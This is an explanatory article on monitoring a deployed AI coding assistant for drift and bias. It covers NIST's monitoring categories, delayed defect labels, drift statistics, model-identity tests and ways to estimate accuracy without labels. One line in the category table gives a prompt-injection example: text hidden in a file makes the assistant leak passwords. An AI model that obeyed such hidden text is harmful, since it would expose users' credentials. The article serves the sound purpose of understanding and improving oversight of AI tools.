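# Monitoring AI-assisted software tools for bias and drift: what it detects, what it misses, and why it cannot guarantee accuracy

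## What does it mean to monitor an AI tool after release?

An AI-assisted software tool is software in which an AI model produces some of the output, such as a coding assistant that proposes lines of code or a help-desk program that drafts replies for staff to send. Monitoring such a tool means measuring it after release. A company might compare this month's outputs with last month's, read user reports, or have people or another AI model check a sample of the tool's work.

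The worked examples below all use one invented coding assistant. It gives programmers 1,000,000 suggestions a month, of which 50,000 are faulty, so its fault rate is 5% and its accuracy is 95%. The company that runs the assistant doesn't know its fault rate or accuracy, so it monitors the assistant to estimate them and to notice when they change.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). They define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, and post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. The report covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not questions such as how many firms have adopted AI. It gives two main reasons for monitoring: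 tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. It also sorts monitoring into six categories, which the right-hand column here applies to the coding assistant.

| Category | NIST's question | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Has the fault rate changed? |
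| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do suggestions arrive quickly from every server? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do programmers understand and correct what they get? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can text hidden in a file make it leak passwords? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the company keep the records its legal duties call for? |
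| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | What happens to programmers' skills and jobs? |

The methods in the sections that follow belong mainly to functionality monitoring. Human factors come in where users' reactions serve as evidence of faults.

NIST's evidence comes from three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and 87 papers. The workshops drew staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and two reviewers sorted the notes and excerpts into themes. This is decent evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it can't show how often monitoring fails. Practitioners reported a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for methods and tools. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. For functionality, Rao and colleagues list a shortage of reliable correct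 answers to compare outputs with.

### What one suggestion leaves behind

Suppose a programmer asks the assistant for code that sets one column of a table to 100 in every row where another column exceeds 5. The assistant adds the open file and the company's standing instructions (the prompt, which the company sometimes revises) and sends everything to a model. The model returns two lines of code. The programmer accepts them, and they go into a product. Months later, someone may or may not discover that they were wrong.

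Anthropic, for example, publishes a list of the data that its coding assistant, Claude Code, can export to a customer's own monitoring system. The log records the time and length of each request, but by default Claude Code redacts the text of both the request and the response. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody can later judge a suggestion from the log alone. The log also includes the model's identifier, a request number, the response time and the amount of text processed. It omits the complete standing instructions unless the customer turns on extra settings, so a company that wants to know which version of its own prompt was used for a suggestion should record a version number itself.

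Claude Code then logs whether an edit to a file was accepted or rejected, the file's programming language, and the source of the decision. That source can be a configuration setting, so an "accept" doesn't prove that a person read the code. The log also counts commits (saved changes to a project) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into it). These fields record events and decisions, but not whether the code was correct.

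Statisticians call such a verdict a label, meaning a trustworthy judgement of what the output should have been, or of whether it was correct. In software, labels often arrive late. Cabral, Minku and colleagues examined ten open-source projects in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* and found that a defect could take up to 11.5 years to come to light. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a passage of theirs that puts the median delay at typically about 90 days or less. If the assistant's faults surfaced with a median delay of 90 days, a company counting known defects three months after a given month's suggestions would have found about 25,000 of the 50,000. It would estimate the fault rate at 2.5%, half the true figure.

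It is tempting to use some later outcome in place of a right answer, for example whether the code is still there after six months. But programmers also rewrite good code when a product's requirements change, and bad code can sit untouched because nobody runs it. Even measuring survival turns out to be delicate. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code by people and AI agents through 215 projects and analysed them in 88 defensible ways. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, programmers modified code from the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code, provided the analysis treated every line as independent. Once it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 gave that result. (For agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices altered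 the size of the difference but not its direction.)

Automated tests give immediate results, but only by their own standard. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) looked at code changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of them. METR does not treat this as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and may fail a different but valid solution. A reported fault rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the standard is stated, since an assistant with a 5% fault rate by its tests could easily have a much higher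 one by the maintainers' judgement.

### Drift, and changes the provider makes

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the outputs, or in what counts as a right answer. Its effect on the fault rate is easiest to see as a sum. Divide the month's requests into slices, such as programming languages. If $w_s$ is the share of requests in slice $s$ and $e_s$ is the fault rate there, the overall fault rate is

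$$r = \sum_s w_s e_s$$

Say 90% of requests concern Python, with a fault rate of 4%, and 10% concern Rust, with a fault rate of 14%. The overall fault rate is then $r = 0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 14\% = 5\%$.

**Input drift**, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of requests, $P(x)$, changes while the distribution of right answers for a given request, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This definition follows *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is about models that predict clinical outcomes, but its definitions also apply to coding assistants. If a large customer moves to Rust and Rust's share of requests rises to 30%, the assistant's overall fault rate becomes 7%. The assistant then makes 20,000 more faulty suggestions a month, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

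**Label shift** means that the proportions of the right answers change while the requests that go with each answer stay the same ($P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this assumption where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of flu, which can become more common among people who cough while its symptoms stay the same. Similarly, a coding assistant that marks code changes "defective" or "clean" might miss 32% of the defective changes and wrongly flag 2% of the clean ones. If one change in ten is defective, its fault rate is 5%. If a rushed release doubles that proportion to one in five, the fault rate rises to 8%. Cabral and colleagues found that the proportion of defective changes varies over time in real projects.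 Label shift mainly concerns tools that sort things into classes, because "the proportions of the right answers" hardly has a meaning when a tool writes code freely.

**Concept drift** means that the right answer to the same request changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes while the mix of requests stays the same. The programmer's request about the two columns is a real example. In pandas, a Python library for tables of data, that instruction can be written as chained assignment, which selects the column and then the rows in two separate steps. Before version 3.0, this might or might not have modified the table. From version 3.0 it never does, and the code has to make the change in one step, for instance with `.loc`. An assistant that keeps suggesting the two-step form gives the same output to the same request, so its log looks the same as before. If the request had included the pandas version,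 though, the move to 3.0 would have changed the request itself and counted as input drift. Whether a change looks like concept drift therefore depends partly on what the tool receives and records.

Papers use these names differently. Cabral and colleagues count a change in $P(y)$ as a form of concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions, not in the right answers. It is worth checking which of the two a monitoring product measures.

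The company or its supplier can also change the tool itself by replacing the model, rewriting the prompt, or altering the serving system (the machines and software that run the model). Suppose a new prompt asks for shorter suggestions and the model begins to leave out error handling. The requests and the right answers stay the same, but the outputs are worse and $e_s$ rises in every slice. Concept drift also raises $e_s$, so the fault rate alone cannot distinguish the two causes. A dated record of versions can at least show whether the company changed anything that week.

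Some provider faults look like drift in the inputs. If an update causes the editor to stop attaching the open file, requests become shorter even though programmers are asking for the same things. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, call such changes unnatural drift, as opposed to natural drift from users or markets. They also stress that many shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

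### Two meanings of bias

A tool has an output bias if its errors repeatedly lean one way. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of recent changes to Python libraries, for example that `numpy.histogram` had replaced `scipy.histogram`. Some of the resulting code still used the old functions. The models they tested, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, so we can infer little about current tools from their failure rates, but any model whose training data stops at some date can favour outdated code in the same way. The direction of errors matters even when the fault rate stays the same, because fifty thousand calls to the same outdated function will all break when customers upgrade the library, while the same number of unrelated errors would cause scattered problems.

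An estimate, on the other hand, is biased when the method of measuring makes it consistently too high or too low. The 2.5% from counting known defects was biased downwards. Pop-up surveys tend to bias estimates upwards. One attendee at NIST's workshops expected users to ignore the surveys, or only unhappy users to respond. If programmers answered after 2% of faulty suggestions and 0.2% of good ones, the company would get 1,000 answers about faulty suggestions and 1,900 about good ones, and would conclude that 34% were faulty. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way would still give 34%.

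In everyday use, "bias" often means unfair treatment of some group of people. Here, a "group gap" means a difference in fault rate or treatment between groups, and it can exist with or without either kind of bias.

### Samples, false alarms and missed changes

One way to avoid a biased selection is a random sample, in which every suggestion has the same chance of selection. Let the company draw 400 of the month's suggestions at random and have experienced programmers check them. They find 20 faulty, which is 5%. Another 400 would probably have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how much room to leave for that. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is

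$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.021$$

or about 2.9% to 7.1%. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it computed this way would contain the true fault rate. In numbers of suggestions, this one runs from 29,000 to 71,000 faulty suggestions a month, which is rather wide. It also covers only the luck of the draw. If the reviewers overlook faults, the interval will sit in the wrong place.

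The company now sets an alarm to go off, and prompt an investigation, whenever a monthly sample of 400 suggestions contains 29 or more faulty ones. If the true fault rate is still 5%, chance alone will cause a false alarm, one where nothing harmful has happened, in about 3 months out of 100. The company can also miss a harmful change because the alarm doesn't go off. If the move to Rust has raised the fault rate to 7%, then about 55 times in 100 the sample will still contain fewer than 29 faulty suggestions, and the company will overlook that month's 20,000 extra faults.

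Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should come with explicit limits on both false alarms (Type I errors) and missed changes (Type II errors). In everyday use, "false alarm" can also mean that a test correctly detected a change in the mix of requests, but the change does no harm. With a fixed sample size, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Lowering the threshold from 29 to 25 would cut missed changes to about 25 in 100 but raise false alarms to about 15 in 100.

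## What do changes in inputs and outputs reveal?

Correct answers to check outputs against are scarce and often arrive late, but the company can count requests and outputs as soon as they arrive. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring systems therefore often use drift as a stand-in for accuracy. A drift check only shows whether this month's traffic differs from earlier traffic by more than chance would explain. A later section considers whether anyone can infer accuracy from drift.

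### A drift check, step by step

The company first chooses a reference period, such as the month after release. It then turns each request or suggestion into something it can count or measure, such as the programming language, the length, or an embedding. An embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Next, the company calculates how far the current month differs from the reference period. Finally, it sets a threshold above which somebody investigates.

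One common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit-scoring model. Divide the requests into $k$ groups. If $q_j$ is group $j$'s share in the reference month and $p_j$ is its share now, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

No term can be negative, so a rise in one group never cancels a fall in another. The usual rule of thumb, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) discuss in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. When the large customer moves to Rust, Python's share falls from 90% to 70% and Rust's rises from 10% to 30%:

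$$\text{PSI} = (0.7 - 0.9)\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + (0.3 - 0.1)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27$$

The company would investigate, and rightly, because the fault rate has risen from 5% to 7%. But the PSI formula uses only each group's share, not its fault rate. If the two groups were programmers with light and dark screens, and the assistant served both equally well, the same move from 90/10 to 70/30 would also give a PSI of 0.27 but harm nobody. A rise in Rust's share from 10% to 15% gives a PSI of only 0.02, yet it adds 5,000 faulty suggestions a month.

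The index also depends on the reference period. Suppose Rust's share climbs from 10% to 30% by one percentage point a month, and the company compares each month with the one before. The index stays at about 0.001 or less for all twenty months, although a comparison with the first month would reach 0.27 by the end. A fixed reference, however, keeps raising alarms about changes that everyone already knows about.

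The thresholds also don't adjust for the number of requests or groups. With ten equally large groups and a sample of 100 requests, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a shift with an average index above 0.25 still produced an index below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets. If even one request this month concerns a language that nobody used in the reference month, the index is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small group can dominate the total and cause a false alarm. It derives a standard error for the index, so that a company can run a statistical test instead of relying on fixed thresholds. It also points to a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln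 2, or about 0.69.

### Three tests that need no groups

Sorting lengths into groups throws information away. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids this by taking, for every length $z$, the share of requests that are no longer than $z$. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two months:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{now}}(z) \right|$$

Suppose 40% of requests in the reference month had at most 200 words, and 55% do now. If no other length gives a bigger gap, then $D = 0.15$. With 1,000 requests from each month, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 less than 5% of the time, so the test would flag this change.

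That works for one number at a time. For embeddings, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel $k$, a score of how similar two requests are. If $x$ and $x'$ are requests from the reference month and $y$ and $y'$ are current ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Suppose two requests from the same month score 0.60 on average, and two from different months score 0.55. The result is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. To find out whether 0.10 is large, the company can run a permutation test. It pools the requests from both months, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the result, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 3 of the random splits reach 0.10, chance is an unlikely explanation.

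The company can also train a classifier to guess which of two months a request came from, then test it on requests held back from training. If the months are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time, and chance would produce 540 or more correct guesses out of 1,000 less than once in a hundred tries. The classifier also ranks requests by how typical they are of the new month, so an engineer can read the top fifty to see what changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the model's answers on such typical cases with the right ones to judge whether a shift was harmful. They needed right answers for only 0.1% to 1% as many cases as the whole sample contained, though they concede that having any right answers is a strong assumption.

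### Trivial differences, false alarms and lost power

With enough data, these tests flag even trivial changes. At 1,000 requests a month, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags a gap only if it reaches 6 percentage points, but at 1,000,000 a month, 0.2 points is enough. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers, half of them men. In a later sample of the same size, the share of men is 50.5%. Few practitioners would care about this change, but it is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15 times in 10,000. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using an effect size, which measures how big the change is regardless of sample size. In this example it is 0.01, below the suggested threshold of 0.1.

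Real datasets can differ even where nobody expects them to. Rabanser and colleagues tested for differences between the training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that comes already divided into the two. They found that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was highly statistically significant but did not harm a digit classifier.

Testing many features multiplies false alarms. If the company tests 200 features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect ten alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.025%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below. In return, the test misses more. With 1,000 requests a month, the smallest gap that it flags rises from about 6 to 9.5 percentage points. (Repeating the tests every month adds a further problem, which belongs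 with the question of when to raise an alarm.)

Each alarm also takes work to explain. Leest and colleagues describe a shop whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign for older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, a competitor's sale might have changed how young customers behave, or a change in the data format might have corrupted the log. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, but the right response could be to wait, retrain the model or repair the pipeline.

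Comparing embeddings can miss a change that affects only a few of their numbers. Suppose a change in the requests shifts one number in the embedding by half a standard deviation, and the company has 200 requests from each month. The shift adds 0.25 to the squared distance between the two monthly averages. If the embedding consisted of that number alone, random variation would change the squared distance by about 0.014, so the shift would be obvious. With 1,000 independent numbers, random variation changes it by about 0.45, which is enough to hide the shift. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, so the loss is smaller in practice, but the problem is general. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) proves that such tests' chance of detecting a real difference falls polynomially as dimensions are added,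 provided the size of the difference is held constant. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) adds that the kind of difference a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test can detect depends on how the sample size compares with the dimension.

The usual remedy is to shorten the list of numbers first. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on deliberately altered images. The best method, which used the outputs of an existing image classifier, detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. It detected only 54% of small shifts, even with 10,000 images. The rates will differ for code, but finding small shifts will still require large samples. Shortening the list can also discard the feature that changed.

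### Checks on generated code and text

For a tool that writes code, simple counts are often more useful than a test on embeddings. The company can record the length of each suggestion and how often the assistant refuses, writes code that a parser rejects as invalid, or gives an explanation in the wrong human language. A jump in refusals might follow a new safety filter, and stray foreign characters might come from a fault in the serving system. The company can also use embeddings to sort suggestions into topic clusters and calculate the PSI over the clusters.

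Automated checks such as parsing are fast enough to run on every suggestion. If a parser normally rejects 0.5% of a million suggestions a month, that is 5,000 rejections, give or take about 140 by chance, so a rise to 8,000 would stand out. A hand-checked sample of 400 would contain about two such errors before the rise and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But a parser would accept code that sets the wrong column to 100, because that code is valid Python.

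Counts from live traffic also change when users' requests change. For example, if Rust suggestions are longer than Python ones, more Rust requests will raise the average length even if the tool hasn't changed. Repeating a fixed set of prompts on a schedule removes this ambiguity. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) every month and, for some, every day. The company still has to allow for randomness, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

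### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known fixed-prompt study. It compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two versions. Running one version twice changed only 3% to 7%, so randomness could not explain the difference. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. The GPT-4 results drew attention, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

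Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't mean it has lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive and which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly use cheaper fine-tuning to change how the model responds. The first version of the study had asked only about primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on a test made of primes and 100% on a test made of composites, even though its skill is the same on both.

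The 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version's 51% is about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. Most of the composites were easy to identify, because Chen and colleagues drew them at random and about 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed those easy cases. The March version could probably recognize even numbers and multiples of five and guessed "prime" otherwise, so it was slightly better than their reply suggests but much worse than its 84% score suggests.

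On code, the reply was clearly right about capability. The June version had started to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which the automatic judge rejected. When Chen and colleagues removed this extra text, they found that the share passing had risen from 52% to 70%. But a company that pastes the model's output straight into a file would still have faced the fall to 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break products. It is worth testing both the raw output, to see whether a product would still work, and the cleaned-up code, to see whether the model's coding ability has changed.

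### Is it still the same model?

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. A customer may also want to know whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it, for example by quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely to save money). In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider's API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model. They then test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution, using a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test that measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same symbol. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization.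 In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints (one model at one provider) that served Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11.

A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily less accurate. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between statistical distance and the difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs were far apart but similarly accurate, often because both were wrong in different ways.

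Later work made such tests cheap enough to run all the time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first symbols of its reply. They estimate that hourly checks cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, they followed 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nearly all involved models with downloadable weights, where a customer might expect more stability. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two would not give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, return these probabilities.

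*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using prompts for which two symbols are almost equally likely to come first in the output, so even a tiny change in the model can change which one appears. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI, the provider of one of these endpoints, reported in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

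Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested a similar monitor by making changes themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change, from 0.7 to 0.6, in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. On live services, one provider of the Kimi K2 model set off an alarm at nearly every check, while the model's developer set off none. After another alarm, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware because a machine had failed. For the coding assistant, such an alarm would be a good reason to rerun the tests on its suggestions, but weak evidence that the suggestions had got worse.

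Finding no change is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audits unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing the test by Gao and colleagues does not certify that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them from the original model. The test can also miss ordinary faults. If 5% of a provider's servers are faulty, the probability that ten test requests all miss them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Claude had faults confined to some servers in 2025.

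### Harm that leaves the distributions unchanged

None of the drift tests above checks outputs against correct answers, so they can miss a rise in faults. Suppose 2% of the assistant's suggestions use the two-step pandas form described earlier, and that form worked in the customers' projects until they upgraded to pandas 3.0. The upgrade raises the fault rate from 5% to 7%, but the PSI stays at zero and an identity test correctly finds no change.

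Harm can also stay hidden when the company tests requests and outputs separately. Suppose the assistant marks code changes "defective" or "clean" with the same error rates as in the earlier example. One change in ten is defective, and the assistant marks 8.6% of all changes as defective and gets 5% wrong. If a software bug then shuffles the verdicts among customers, the assistant still marks 8.6% as defective but gets about 17% wrong. A test on pairs of request and verdict could detect the shuffling, although it would still miss the pandas fault.

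Every comparison treats the reference period as normal. The assistant made 50,000 faulty suggestions in its first month. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate a year later, the two months match and the comparison raises no alert. Fixed prompts with known correct answers can expose some of these original faults, but only those that someone thought to test for.

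## Can accuracy be estimated without knowing the right answers?

A drift check can show that requests have changed, but it doesn't measure how the change affected accuracy. Several methods try to estimate accuracy after the change by combining old cases that people have checked with new, unchecked requests and outputs. On standard test collections, the estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But each method depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the unchecked data can't show whether that assumption is true.

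### Reweighting old cases

Suppose the coding assistant has a higher fault rate than usual and receives two kinds of request. It answers kind A correctly 95% of the time and kind B 75% of the time. Last month 80% of requests were of kind A, so overall accuracy was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. This month half are of each kind.

Reweighting estimates the new accuracy without checking any new suggestions. Take 1,000 checked cases from last month: 800 of kind A, of which 40 were faulty, and 200 of kind B, of which 50 were faulty. Kind A's share has fallen from 80% to 50%, so each old A case now counts as 50/80 = 0.625 of a case, and each old B case as 50/20 = 2.5. The weighted number of faults is 40 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5 = 150 in 1,000, which gives an accuracy of 85%. In general,

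$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right]$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ the right answer and $f(x)$ the tool's output. The last factor is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. As Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, this formula is correct under input drift, where the right answer to each request stays the same. It also needs every kind of new request to have occurred among the old ones, so no weight can help with a programming language that nobody used last month. Real requests don't come sorted into two kinds, either. The company has to estimate the ratio from features of the requests, and a few old cases with very large weights can dominate the result.

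Under label shift, the weights depend on the right answers instead. The company doesn't have the new right answers, but it can infer their proportions from the tool's outputs. The tool for marking code changes in the earlier example catches 68% of defective changes and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. When one in ten changes was defective, it therefore flagged 8.6% of all changes. If it now flags 15.2%, and those two rates still hold, the new share of defective changes $\pi$ must satisfy $0.68\pi + 0.02(1-\pi) = 0.152$. That gives $\pi = 20\%$ and a fault rate of 8%.

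### Average thresholded confidence

Many models give a probability for each possible answer. Averaging the highest probabilities gives an estimate of accuracy, but the estimate is often too high on unfamiliar inputs because models are often overconfident on them. When Garg and colleagues tried this on newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the estimate was off by 18 percentage points on average, and still off by 6 points after they rescaled the probabilities to fit the original data.

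Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs a score $s$ that is higher when the model is more confident. The score can be the highest probability, or the negative entropy, which is high when a few answers hold most of the probability. The first step is to find the threshold $t$ at which the share of old cases scoring below $t$ equals the old error rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathbb{1}[s(f(x)) < t]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\big]$$

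The estimated error on new data is then the share of new cases that score below the same threshold:

$$\text{ATC} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\mathbb{1}[s(f(x)) < t]\big]$$

Say people have checked 1,000 of the tool's verdicts on code changes and found 50 wrong. If exactly 50 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold $t$ is 0.62. If 7% of this month's verdicts have a confidence below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 7%.

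ATC can estimate the number of wrong verdicts correctly without identifying which ones are wrong. Of the 50 verdicts below the confidence threshold, perhaps 30 are wrong and 20 are right, while another 20 wrong verdicts score above it. The total is still correct on new data as long as those last two groups remain equal in size. Garg and colleagues prove that they do in a simple artificial problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, when only the misleading feature's link to the right answer changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

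ATC suits tools that choose from a list. A coding assistant writes free text, so the company would have to invent a confidence score, such as the average probability of the symbols in a suggestion. A suggestion can score well on that measure and still set the wrong column to 100.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train two copies of a model on the same data with different random choices, and use how often they disagree on new inputs to estimate the error rate. The idea is that the copies will agree where the training data determined the answer and differ where it didn't.

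Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement for an alarm, which they call D3M. It doesn't estimate accuracy but tries to detect that accuracy has fallen. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the model learns a probability distribution instead of a single set of scores, so that the monitor can draw many slightly different sets of answers to the same inputs.
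2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of old inputs that the model did not train on, draws many sets of answers, and records the highest rate at which any set differs from the model's main answers. It repeats this for many batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor does the same with a batch of new inputs, and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, say, 90% of the normal ones.

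If nothing has changed, that threshold gives a false alarm about one time in ten. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that they knew had lowered accuracy. The table shows how often D3M detected them.

| Test | 10 new inputs | 20 new inputs | 50 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
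| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs. On the photographs, a classifier test and an MMD test like those in the last section detected the shift only 4% and 5% of the time with 50 inputs. But on the heart-disease records, the classifier test detected the shift 98% of the time, so D3M isn't always better than a drift test.

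D3M has a clearer advantage when a change does no harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether hospital patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on later data, half a year at a time. Accuracy hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients of other ages to the test data, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best alternatives.

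The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of D3M for tasks with two possible answers. It requires that the rule for right answers stay the same and that the new inputs not be too far from the old ones. Even then, more data won't help in some cases. This happens when the models that would have done about as well as the deployed one on the old data can differ from it no more on the new inputs than on the old. The chance of detecting harm is then only about as high as the false alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model to begin with, which makes this less likely.

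### When language models agree on the wrong answer

A company that rents a language model can't usually retrain its last layer, but it can ask a second model the same question, or ask the same model several times. Agreement is then only informative if the mistakes don't coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often they do. If one model wrongly accepts a share $a$ of a set of false claims and the other a share $b$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

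$$ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the two models would both accept 0.5% of the false claims if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, and the highest possible share is 5%. Anyone who has only the two models' answers doesn't know $a$, $b$ or $r$.

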